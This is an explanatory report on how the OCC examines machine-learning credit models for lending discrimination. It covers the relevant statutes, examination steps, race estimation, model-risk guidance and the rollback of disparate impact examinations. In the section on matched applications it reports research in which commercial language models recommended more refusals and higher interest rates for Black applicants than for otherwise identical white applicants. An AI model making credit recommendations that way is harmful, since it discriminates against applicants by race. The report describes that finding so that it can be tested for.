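# How the OCC supervises machine-learning credit underwriting for lending discrimination

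## Lending law, the OCC's role and the 2019 statement on alternative data

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is the U.S. federal agency that charters and supervises national banks and supervises federal savings associations. Its examiners check that these banks are financially sound and obey the law, including the laws against discrimination in lending. Banks increasingly approve and price loans with machine-learning models, which estimate an applicant's chance of default from patterns in past loans. Such a model can put applicants of one race or sex at a disadvantage even when neither is among its inputs. The OCC's options for addressing this depend on two statutes, a split of authority with another agency, and guidance. The guidance aimed most directly at new kinds of lending data dates from December 2019.

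### Two statutes and two kinds of discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) bans discrimination in any credit transaction, from a credit card to a business loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the act. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in housing, including home loans. A mortgage lender must therefore obey both laws, while a card issuer must obey only ECOA. The table follows *Fair Lending* (2022), a review of the OCC's work in this area by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

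| | ECOA | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | All credit, consumer and business | Mortgages, home improvement loans and other home credit |
| Characteristics in both laws | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex |
| Characteristics in one law only | Marital status, age, income from public assistance, good-faith use of consumer credit rights | Familial status, disability |
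| Examiner of national banks with assets up to $10 billion | OCC | OCC |
| Examiner of national banks with assets above $10 billion | CFPB | OCC |

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, openly or covertly. Suppose two people apply for the same car loan with the same income and the same two late payments on file. The loan officer asks the white applicant what happened, accepts the explanation and approves the loan, but turns the Black applicant down without asking. This is disparate treatment even if the officer feels no hostility. Covert disparate treatment often uses a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are closely correlated. For example, a lender might avoid certain postcodes because of who lives there. Choosing a neutral criterion as a proxy still counts as intentional discrimination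 under the current Regulation B, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, whatever the lender intended. Suppose a bank makes no mortgages below $150,000 in a city where Black applicants mostly buy cheaper houses. The rule does not refer to race, but if it shuts out a far larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants, the bank would need a good business reason for it. Regulation B called this the "effects test" in wording that dated from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group.

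The OCC stopped examining for disparate impact in July 2025. The CFPB's new rule, under which ECOA does not provide for disparate impact liability, took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Disparate impact liability still exists under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. The change therefore matters most for cards, car loans and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

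### Who examines whom

On 30 September 2021, the OCC supervised 1,118 institutions with $14.9 trillion in assets. Because of the $10 billion asset threshold, the CFPB was responsible for ECOA compliance at the 72 largest banks and their affiliates, which held about 96% of those assets, according to GAO. The OCC checked ECOA compliance at the other roughly 1,000 banks, which together held about $600 billion.

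If a very large national bank uses a discriminatory credit card model, the CFPB is responsible for examining the bank for that discrimination under ECOA. The OCC still examines mortgage lending under the Fair Housing Act at all the banks it supervises, whatever their size. It also has to see that banks manage their risks safely, and a badly built credit model is a risk regardless of whom it harms.

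The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable. Such evidence is usually something a person said or wrote, which is seldom available for a model trained on repayment records.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to report the race, ethnicity, sex and age of mortgage borrowers. For most other loans, lenders generally may not collect this information, so anyone checking a credit card or car loan model for racial gaps must first estimate applicants' race.

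### From scorecards to machine learning

To build a traditional scorecard, a lender picks perhaps a dozen characteristics, divides each into bands and gives every band a number of points. The lender then adds up an applicant's points and compares the total with a cut-off. Familiar credit scores use similarly few factors. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) lists the weights in a traditional score as 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types.

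Statisticians usually derive a scorecard's points from past loans too, but a machine-learning developer fixes less in advance. With a scorecard, a person chooses the inputs and decides that their effects add up. With machine learning, the developer supplies a large file of past loans, each with what the lender knew about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid, and an algorithm searches for the combination of inputs that best separates the loans that were repaid from those that weren't. One common method builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

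This lets the model capture interactions between inputs. On a scorecard, a six-month-old bank account might lower the score of every applicant who has one by 20 points. A tree-based model can apply that penalty only to applicants whose deposits are also irregular, and not to those who receive a salary every month. A person could follow such rules on paper with three or four inputs, but the Federal Reserve describes complex models with thousands of data points.

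Many of the new inputs are alternative data, meaning information not usually found in credit reports or loan applications. GAO's *Financial Technology* (2019) lists utility payments, cash flow statements, education, social media activity and internet browser history as examples. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that online lenders often use machine learning to find links between such data and default. Their models reach national banks through partnerships in which the online lender evaluates the applicant and the bank makes the loan.

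According to the Federal Reserve, a simple model built on a few bank-account measures can have a clear, logical connection to creditworthiness, but a complex one built on non-financial data may contain variables that predict repayment yet have "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness". Many models that use alternative data have also never been through a full business cycle, so nobody knows how well they will predict in a recession.

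(The OCC's own vocabulary has shifted. Following an executive order of October 2026, an examiner framework from the OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The term implies no superhuman ability. Ordinary credit models fall under separate guidance on model risk.)

### How a model finds race or sex without being told

Leaving race out of a model's inputs does little if race can be inferred from the other inputs combined. Suppose that 20% of applicants belong to some group, and that a certain trait, such as living in a particular district, is twice as common inside the group as outside it. Knowing that an applicant has the trait raises the estimated chance of membership from 20% to 33%. With three such traits the chance is 67%, and with five it is 89%, if the traits are independent of one another within each group. Real traits overlap,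 so the chance rises more slowly, but a model may have thousands of them to use.

An applicant's sex is no harder to infer. Field of study, occupation and the shops on a bank statement all differ on average between men and women, and a degree from a women's college is almost enough by itself to identify an applicant as a woman.

An algorithm can pick up racial patterns without being designed to, because it keeps whatever reduces its prediction errors, and race can help predict default in past loan data for reasons unrelated to character. Wealth is a plausible one. In 2019, according to figures GAO cites, a typical Black family had one eighth as much wealth as a typical white family, and a typical Hispanic family had one fifth as much. Savings help a borrower keep up payments after losing a job, but a credit report does not show them. If the developer has no good measure of wealth, the fitted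 model will use a combination of inputs that tracks race as a partial substitute. Past decisions can add to the problem. A lender knows how a loan turned out only if it made the loan, so the training data include few borrowers from groups it used to turn away.

Removing the problematic input rarely solves the problem without drawbacks. If the developer removes the postcode, other inputs such as the nearest branch and the local utility company still carry much of the same information. An input such as overdraft history may correlate with race but also help predict the borrower's ability to repay, in which case removing it makes the model less accurate for everyone.

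A developer who selects an input because it tracks race has committed disparate treatment. That doctrine is a poor fit when an algorithm builds the proxy from forty innocuous inputs and no employee intended or noticed it. Disparate impact covered such cases, so its removal probably matters more for machine-learning models than for loan officers.

### The statement of 3 December 2019

The OCC issued its main guidance on alternative data after lenders asked for more clarity. In *Financial Technology* (2018), GAO examined online lenders and reported that personal loans at the firms it interviewed grew from $2.5 billion in 2013 to $17.7 billion in 2017. Nine of the 11 lenders said more guidance on alternative data would help, and banks that partnered with such firms wanted it too. GAO recommended that the CFPB and the banking regulators tell lenders in writing how to use alternative data appropriately,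 including what to consider when choosing types of data.

The Federal Reserve Board, the CFPB, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration and the OCC responded a year later with the *Interagency Statement on the Use of Alternative Data in Credit Underwriting* (2019). The OCC sent the statement to banks and all its examining staff as Bulletin 2019-62, *Consumer Compliance* (2019), and specified there that it applied to every national bank and federal savings association using alternative data in underwriting.

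The agencies were mostly encouraging about alternative data. They wrote that it might make credit decisions faster and more accurate, lower the cost of credit, get some borrowers better terms and help lenders evaluate people outside the mainstream credit system. The Federal Reserve later estimated that about 32 million American adults cannot get a traditional credit score, 7 million because they have no credit history and 25 million because their credit files contain too little information.

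The agencies were most favorable toward cash-flow data, the record of money entering and leaving a bank account. They reasoned that lenders have always used income and expenses to judge whether a borrower can repay, so software that does this from account records extends an old practice. The data are specific to the borrower and come from a reliable source, the customer can expressly permit access, and the lender can generally explain the result to the applicant, as the law on refusals may require. The agencies saw a particular benefit for people who earn steadily from several sources instead of one job. They concluded that data directly related to a person's finances "may present lower risks than other data".

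The agencies' 2019 statement is sensible on cash-flow data as far as it goes, but it does not distinguish between summary figures and itemised transactions. A monthly average balance reveals little about who the customer is, while a list of transactions can include donations to a church, money sent to relatives abroad and a hairdresser's name.

The agencies also viewed "second look" programmes favourably. In these, a lender uses alternative data only for applicants it would otherwise refuse, so the new data can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse. A second look can still widen a gap between groups. If a bank refuses 100 men and 100 women, then approves 30 of the men and 10 of the women on a second look, no applicant is worse off, but the men gain 20 more approvals than the women. The agencies wrote only that second looks must also comply with consumer protection law.

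Under the 2019 statement, a firm should thoroughly analyse the relevant laws before using alternative data. Riskier data call for stronger compliance work, including testing, monitoring and controls. Firms may consult their regulator while planning. The statement's footnotes refer to the notices that lenders must send refused applicants and to the 2011 guidance on model risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Federal Reserve and the OCC have since replaced that guidance.

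### What the agencies left open

In the 2019 statement, the agencies did not list acceptable or unacceptable data, so a bank could not learn from it whether it could use an applicant's field of study. They did not mention education or social media, although GAO had used a college degree as its example of the problem. They also did not use the words "discrimination" or "machine learning". They called for "appropriate testing" but did not name a method, a size of gap that should cause concern, or a way to test for racial gaps when the lender has no data on race.

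The agencies had some reason to stay general in 2019. They described automated cash-flow analysis as a rapidly developing area and said they might provide more information as they learned. A list of approved inputs might have become outdated, and an input that is harmless in one model can act as a proxy for a protected characteristic in another. Staying general is harder to justify seven years later. The regulators asked the public about artificial intelligence in 2021 and issued guidance on banks' outside partners in 2023, but that guidance does not cover alternative data. In March 2026, GAO still classed its recommendation to the OCC as only partially addressed, saying that banks had no specific direction.

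Early industry commentary read the 2019 statement as qualified support for alternative data. American Banker's headline was *Regulators give wary nod to use of alternative data in underwriting*. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Agencies Encourage Alternative Data In Credit Underwriting If Done Right* said the agencies had stopped "short of a full-throated endorsement" and advised firms to test their data for fair lending problems. FedFin's *Analysis of Alternative Consumer Finance Data Standards* saw possible regulatory relief for cash-flow data and second looks, but judged that lenders would need further assurances for anything else.

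Lenders have since moved in roughly the direction the agencies favoured. Synchrony, a large card issuer, now uses cash-flow data in its underwriting model with the customer's consent, its executives told the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Some banks have also begun making small loans based partly or wholly on such data, according to the Federal Reserve. The 2019 statement's influence on these changes is uncertain, because automation also changed the economics of small loans. A $500 loan repaid in three instalments at 36% a year brings in about $30, which does not pay for an employee to read bank statements.

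Consumer advocates have focused their criticism on the law underlying the 2019 statement. NCLC argues that the CFPB's removal of the effects test contradicts 50 years of congressional, judicial and regulatory authority. If the CFPB's reading stands, the legal analysis that the statement says banks should do before using new data will cover less for non-mortgage loans, at least under federal law, even if the statement's text stays the same.

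The OCC's records suggest that it has not withdrawn the statement. In January 2026 Bulletin 2019-62 was still on the agency's list of *2019 Bulletins*, which drops bulletins once they are rescinded. In May the OCC's register of rescinded bulletins listed 2019-60 and 2019-63 but not 2019-62, though the register may run some months behind. On 8 October 2026 Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve System periodical, reprinted *Alternative Data* (2026), which presents the statement as the regulators' guidance on the subject.

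## How OCC examiners review lending decisions and the models behind them

An OCC examiner can review a credit model during a fair lending examination, to check whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, or during ordinary supervision, to check whether the bank built and controls the model soundly. The fair lending procedure is in the *Fair Lending* booklet (2023), part of the OCC's manual for examiners. In July 2025 the OCC removed the booklet's references to disparate impact. The remaining text explains how to find disparate treatment, and most of it concerns decisions by loan officers.

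### The examination, step by step

Examiners begin by assessing fair lending risk, which they do at every bank with retail lending in each supervisory cycle of 12 to 18 months, according to GAO. They rate the risk as low, moderate or high, and the bank's management of it from strong to weak. The booklet lists machine learning and alternative data among the changes that can raise the risk. The OCC also screens banks' lending data every year, but only for mortgages.

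The examiners then choose a "focal point", usually one loan product, one protected group and one outcome. For example, they might compare refusals of Hispanic applicants for home purchase loans over the past year with approvals of white applicants. They normally need a minimum number of files, but a striking pattern can justify going ahead with fewer. In one of the booklet's examples, a bank approved almost all of 100 white applicants and refused all four Black applicants.

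At least a month before the visit, examiners send the bank a list of the documents they want. They check the bank's data against a sample of loan files and interview its underwriters about how they apply the bank's criteria. Examiners later compare the bank's explanations with what the underwriters said in these interviews.

If the number of applications is manageable, examiners compare files by hand. They set aside the clearly qualified and clearly unqualified applicants, because discrimination is more likely in borderline cases, where a loan officer can choose to help. For each reason for refusal, they use the refused applicant from the protected group who came closest to qualifying as a benchmark, then look for approved applicants from the comparison group who were no better qualified.

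When examiners compare applicants, they have to allow for help the bank gave one but not the other. Suppose a bank counts a white applicant's short-term overtime pay, which lowers his debt payments to 42% of his income, and approves him. It refuses a Black applicant at 46% without counting her overtime, which would have lowered her ratio to 41%. Under the booklet, which is the source of these figures, examiners should use 41% as her ratio. The bank then has to explain why it approved the weaker application.

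When there are many applications, the OCC's statisticians usually fit a regression instead. The regression estimates how the chance of refusal varies with debt, income, credit score and the bank's other criteria, and whether race still makes a difference among applicants who match on all of them. Examiners may also read some files to check for data errors or bank policies that the regression left out.

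The bank answers in writing, and at least two examiners attend any discussion of the findings. The bank must give the reason it acted on at the time. An examiner who notices a late payment in a refused applicant's file can't assume that this was why the bank refused. If the bank says it favoured existing customers, examiners check whether it also favoured those in the protected group. A bank can't defend opposite decisions on near-identical applicants as close calls, but it may be able to defend lending to an unqualified celebrity for the prestige.

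Examiners can find a potential violation from a single pair of files. If the OCC has reason to believe that a bank under its ECOA authority engaged in a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, it must refer the matter to the Justice Department. Repeated or institutionalised discrimination almost always meets that standard, but isolated or accidental cases do not. A model that applies the same discriminatory rule to every applicant would presumably count as institutionalised.

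The OCC examines few banks this closely. GAO counted 63 fair lending examinations in 2020, when the agency supervised more than 1,000 banks. The number had fallen significantly since 2018, after the OCC changed how it screened midsize and community banks. OCC staff said the new process was more targeted. Examiners had generally reviewed one lending activity per bank, but were now to review every activity the screening flagged, as resources allowed. GAO replied that the OCC had not assessed whether fewer examinations meant it was missing more problems.

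GAO also read the files of 15 examinations from 2018 to 2020. In the ten on loan approval or pricing, examiners generally followed the procedures consistently. The other five concerned redlining, in which a bank avoids lending in an area because of who lives there. GAO found that the guidance for these examinations was outdated and that examiners' practices were inconsistent. The OCC generally agreed with GAO's recommendations and issued the current booklet seven months later.

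In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted rules that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The effect on fair lending work is uncertain, because a bank can violate ECOA without endangering its finances.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

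Home Mortgage Disclosure Act data do not cover credit cards, car loans or personal loans, so the booklet allows examiners to estimate race, ethnicity or sex from other information for these products. It leaves the choice of method to the agency's specialists.

The usual method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of surnames with figures on who lives in each neighbourhood:

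P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose a population is 80% white and 20% Black, and half the people with a certain surname are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in a district that is 60% Black. Black people are three times as common there as in the whole population, and white people are half as common. The odds that the applicant is Black therefore rise from 1:1 to 6:1, which raises the estimated probability from 50% to 86%. If the district were 5% Black, the estimate would fall to 17%.

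The formula assumes that, within each race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. It works better for groups with distinctive surnames, such as Hispanic Americans, than for Black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans. Estimates for Black applicants therefore depend heavily on address, and those living in mostly white neighbourhoods tend to be misclassified as white. If these applicants are also better off than the average Black applicant, a statistician who counts only people with a high estimated chance of being Black will leave out many of them and overstate the gap in approvals.

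Such estimates can still reveal a difference across thousands of loans, but they are much weaker evidence about the two applicants in a file comparison.

### What disparate treatment by a model looks like

File comparison works poorly on automated decisions because a conventional model can't fail it when three conditions hold: the score alone decides, staff handled both applications alike beforehand, and the bank's use of the scoring system is lawful. Such a model gives applicants with the same inputs the same score. If the inputs differ, the booklet says that under those conditions the applicants are not "similarly situated".

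Regression has a similar problem. Suppose a bank approves everyone who scores above 600 and rejects everyone else. If the statisticians include the score in their regression, race will add no explanatory power, because the score alone determines every decision. If they leave it out and use only income, debt and payment history, a racial gap may appear, but the bank can answer that its model also considered other legitimate information, and the dispute is then about the model's inputs.

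The simplest violation is to include a protected characteristic among those inputs. Under the booklet, the bank should disclose every factor it scores. Age is the only protected characteristic a bank may score, provided the system is statistically sound and the bank treats applicants over 62 no less favourably than younger ones. The bank may also use one scorecard for applicants under, say, 25 and another for everyone else. A separate scorecard or a different cut-off for women would be overt disparate treatment, as would a credit limit that depended on marital status.

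A proxy is harder to find. The booklet allows examiners to check the variables in a scoring system for proxies, and CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes the same kind of check. One reasonable test is whether an input still predicts default among applicants of the same race. If customers of a grocery chain default at the same rate as other applicants of their race, the chain's name helps the model only by revealing race. Testing inputs one at a time will miss a proxy that the model builds from many of them.

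In one of the booklet's objectives, the OCC warned that machine learning and alternative data could raise the risk of disparate impact, and told examiners to consult its statisticians when they could not assess a scoring algorithm themselves. The OCC has since removed that objective. Under Bulletin 2025-16 (OCC, 2025), examiners also no longer request a bank's internal disparate impact analysis. This probably makes proxies harder to find too, since an unexplained racial gap is often the first sign of one.

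The old methods still work well for reviewing decisions that staff make around the model. Staff can approve an applicant whose score is too low (a "low-side override") or refuse one whose score is high enough (a "high-side override"). Suppose the cut-off is 600 and a loan officer approves a white applicant with 585 because of a long relationship with the bank. The examiner looks for Black applicants whom the bank refused despite a score of at least 585 and an equally long relationship. Frequent overrides are a warning sign, as are overrides with "other" as the recorded reason.

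Staff can also treat people differently before the model runs, for example by helping one applicant document extra income. To detect this, examiners take 50 refused applicants from the protected group who scored just below the cut-off and 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it. They check whether staff described both groups' qualifications and helped them in the same way. A bank that automates the whole process removes these opportunities for staff to discriminate.

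### Matched applications and language models

A language model can read names, addresses and free text, so race can affect its answer even when no field records race. A matched-application experiment tests for this by submitting the same application several times and changing only the applicant's race. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang used this method in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They varied the applicant's race and credit score in 1,000 real mortgage applications to create 6,000 versions, then asked commercial language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

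The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. The gap was largest for applicants with low scores. When the researchers told the model to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

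The size of these gaps is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer. A bank would not normally put race in the file, so the effect in practice would depend on how much a model inferred from other details. But the method is still useful, and it fits the OCC's current policy. If changing only the race in a file changes the model's answer, that is disparate treatment on its face, and under the booklet examiners do not have to show prejudice or a conscious intention to discriminate. The OCC could ask banks for such a test without going back to disparate impact.

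### From credit scoring guidance to Bulletin 2026-13

The OCC has also issued guidance on how banks should manage their models. Bulletin 1997-24 covered credit scoring and had an appendix on safety and compliance issues. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on model risk, covering models of every kind, which the OCC published as Bulletin 2011-12. The agencies asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge its design and results. A 2021 handbook booklet described how examiners should review this work.

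The OCC rescinded all three on 17 April 2026 with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The replacement, issued with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, still covers development, testing, validation, monitoring, governance and products bought from vendors. It applies to machine-learning models that score loan applicants, but not to generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies called generative and agentic AI novel and rapidly evolving.

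The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many or complex models. The OCC's ECOA work, however, is limited to banks with no more than $10 billion in assets. At the larger banks, the OCC therefore checks models for both soundness and discrimination only in home lending.

Bulletin 2026-13 also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The change is limited because an OCC rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, already bars examiners from formally criticising a bank for failing to follow any supervisory guidance, although they may cite guidance as an example of sound practice. Banks still had reason to treat the 2011 guidance as binding because, according to American Banker, GAO concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

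Good model management helps with fair lending only indirectly. A validator who checks the training data and the reasons for each input may notice a proxy for race. But the validator mainly checks whether the model predicts accurately, and such a proxy can improve accuracy. The OCC's summary of the new guidance does not list fair lending among its topics. The July 2025 version of the *Fair Lending* booklet still refers examiners who need to judge a scoring system's soundness to the 2011 bulletin and the handbook booklet, both now rescinded.

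### The November 2026 framework and its critics

Bulletin 2026-54, issued on 4 November 2026, partly fills the gap that the April guidance left for generative and agentic AI. It gives examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, or Super Intelligence, and lists credit decisions first among the uses. A footnote keeps conventional models under the April guidance, Bulletin 2026-13. That guidance therefore still covers a tree-based model that scores applicants, while the new framework covers a language model that reads bank statements and recommends a decision. If a language model turns the statements into inputs for the tree-based model, an examiner would presumably need to use both.

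The framework has 16 components, from data governance to internal audit. The OCC suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. In its example, a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. On this reasoning, a system that refuses loans should be rated much riskier than one that summarises meetings.

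Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the framework on 23 November. It argued that the framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It also said the OCC had left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and was inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk.

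The first charge is partly right. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework's section on compliance (2.8) affirms that banks' legal obligations are unchanged and warns that complex, opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. The OCC therefore recognised the problem of unexplained decisions, but it only suggests that a bank "may consider" compliance at each stage of a system's life, which leaves the bank to work out what fair lending requires.

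Better Markets' criticism about boards is weaker. Under the governance component, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, the board and senior management may set an appetite for AI risk, name accountable executives and receive information on important uses. This role is optional, and the component lacks the plain statement of ultimate responsibility that Better Markets wanted. The same passage helps explain the complaint about inconsistency, because elsewhere the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and says banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. A bank may still choose to define one, so the two positions are compatible, but an examiner could fairly ask which the OCC prefers.

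Better Markets may also have aimed its fair lending complaint at the wrong document. Many of the models lenders now use to refuse credit are conventional ones, which the footnote leaves under Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC withdrew the 1997 compliance appendix on credit scoring in that bulletin, so the complaint applies at least as well to it.

The OCC favors flexible guidance because banks differ and the technology keeps changing. It expects to update the framework regularly, and it does not want banks to use it as a checklist, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance as making room for responsible innovation. American Banker's commentary agreed that rules for older statistical models suited language models badly and had slowed careful use of them,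 but warned against removing a framework without replacing it.

The banks' argument has some merit. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) notes that machine learning can predict default better and help lenders serve people they have overlooked, and a rigid rule could delay those gains. But rapid change is a better reason not to prescribe how a bank builds a model than not to prescribe how it tests the results, because a matched-application test works the same way on a new language model as on an older one.

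The agencies may still become more specific. In April they promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", and in May Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the agencies have published it since.

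## Disparate impact: how it is measured, why the OCC stopped examining for it and who objects

A credit model can apply the same formula to everyone and still refuse far more Black applicants than the bank's business requires. Disparate impact covers unjustified harm from a neutral rule like this. OCC examiners could use it to ask whether a different model would refuse fewer Black applicants and serve the bank about as well, but they no longer do so.

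### The three-step test

In a disparate impact case, the challenger must first show that a policy falls disproportionately on a protected group. The lender then has to show that the policy meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. Even then, the challenger can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is another policy that meets the need about as well with a smaller disparity between groups. The old commentary to Regulation B, which appears in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), protected a lender only if its need could not "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate".

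For loan approvals, the usual measure of the gap is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. Analysts often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal employment guidelines, but neither ECOA nor the Fair Housing Act sets a threshold. The ratio can hide a large gap in denial rates when a bank approves nearly everyone. If a bank approves 98% of white applicants and 93% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.95, well above 0.80, but the bank denies Black applicants three and a half times as often as white applicants.

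Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants want a personal loan, and the bank's developers have built two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 600 (60%) | 590 (59%) |
| Black applicants approved | 420 (42%) | 490 (49%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | 5.0% | 5.1% |

If the bank uses model A, the ratio of 0.70 is enough to start a disparate impact inquiry. The bank will answer that model A predicts default well, which is probably true. The case then depends on model B, which approves 70 more Black applicants and 10 fewer white applicants, and has a default rate a tenth of a percentage point higher. The bank might argue that model B doesn't work "as well". The old commentary didn't specify how much accuracy a lender had to give up, so whether that argument succeeded was a matter of judgement.

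An examiner looking only for disparate treatment may never consider the choice between the two models. Neither model uses race, and an examiner who compares files will find consistent treatment under both. Unless the developers chose an input as a proxy for race, the examiner has no disparate treatment to report. Even if the developers built model B and rejected it, their knowledge of the gap does not prove that they intended it.

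### How lenders search for alternatives

A developer needs the race of past applicants, or estimates of it, to look for a model B, but the finished model does not take race as an input. In the simplest search, the developer removes one input at a time, retrains the model and records how accuracy and the ratio change. An input that adds a lot to the gap and little to accuracy is a good candidate for removal. Developers can also train hundreds of versions with different settings, because models with almost the same overall accuracy often score individual applicants differently.

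A more direct method is to make the algorithm minimise two things at once:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary model. As the developer raises λ, the gap narrows and accuracy usually falls, so the bank must choose a value. It should then test the resulting model on applicants outside the training data, because a gap that closed in that data may reopen among new applicants.

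Lenders can buy help with these searches. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a non-profit civil rights group, runs a platform called FairLens for comparing the techniques, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A lender that doesn't want to reveal its model can test a substitute model that behaves similarly.

The cost depends on how much of the gap the lender tries to close. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, in *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2022), compared several techniques on real lending data and concluded that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost. But they studied gaps between younger and older applicants, and racial gaps may be harder to narrow.

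Closing a gap completely can be expensive. Hardt, Price and Srebro simulated lending with 301,536 credit scores from 2003 in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A single cut-off for all racial groups earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, while separate cut-offs that equalised approval rates earned 69.8%. Separate cut-offs by race would also be overt disparate treatment. Because the simulation forced equality onto a fixed score, it provides little evidence about the cost of moving from model A to model B.

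Even a small loss of accuracy can cause a dispute. Upstart, an online lender that works with partner banks, agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy Upstart should give up to narrow the gap.

### Is the search itself discrimination?

A bank that picks one model over another because it approves more Black applicants has, in a sense, made a decision based on race. The CFPB argues that disparate impact pushes lenders to balance approvals by race in this way, and quotes Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed minority candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable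 for disparate impact.

The Court also said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A bank comparing models before launch is in much the same position, because it isn't taking away an approval that any applicant has earned, and it will apply the same formula to everyone. The argument is weaker if the bank replaces a working model after seeing whom it approved.

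The National Fair Housing Alliance adds that credit is not zero-sum, since approving one creditworthy person doesn't require refusing another. It also notes that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing in five decades of disparate impact compliance under ECOA. These are fair points, but the group goes too far in saying that removing barriers disadvantages nobody, because model B turns down some white applicants whom model A would have approved.

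Lenders now have more reason to worry about this objection. A card issuer can no longer justify a search for alternatives as a way to avoid federal liability under the CFPB's rule. The new commentary also treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if a lender designs it as a proxy with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. Removing an input because it predicts race but not default should be safe, while adding one because it favours a particular group looks much riskier.

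### Executive Order 14281 and Bulletin 2025-16

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", on the ground that it conflicts with the Constitution, civil rights law and American ideals. A president can't repeal a statute or a regulation by executive order, but can tell agencies what to stop enforcing.

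On 14 July 2025, the OCC told banks in Bulletin 2025-16 that its examiners would no longer request, review, reach conclusions on or follow up on a bank's disparate impact risk, its internal analysis of that risk or its procedures for assessing it. The ban on follow-up presumably covers concerns examiners had already raised. The policy applies to every bank the OCC supervises, including community banks.

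Besides revising the *Fair Lending* booklet, the OCC began removing references to disparate impact from its other publications. It still carries out its risk assessments, mortgage data screening and examinations, but only to look for disparate treatment.

The OCC cited only the executive order as its reason. It did not argue that disparate impact was bad law or that examining for it had failed. Regulation B still contained the effects test, so for the next year the OCC declined to check for a violation that the regulation recognised. Disparate impact is still a recognised violation in home lending, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act covers it, and the OCC still does not check for it.

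Banks can still test their own models. Some may test more candidly now that examiners won't ask for the results, though a private plaintiff could. But a bank that finds a large disparity and does nothing about it no longer has to explain why to the OCC.

### The CFPB's reading of ECOA

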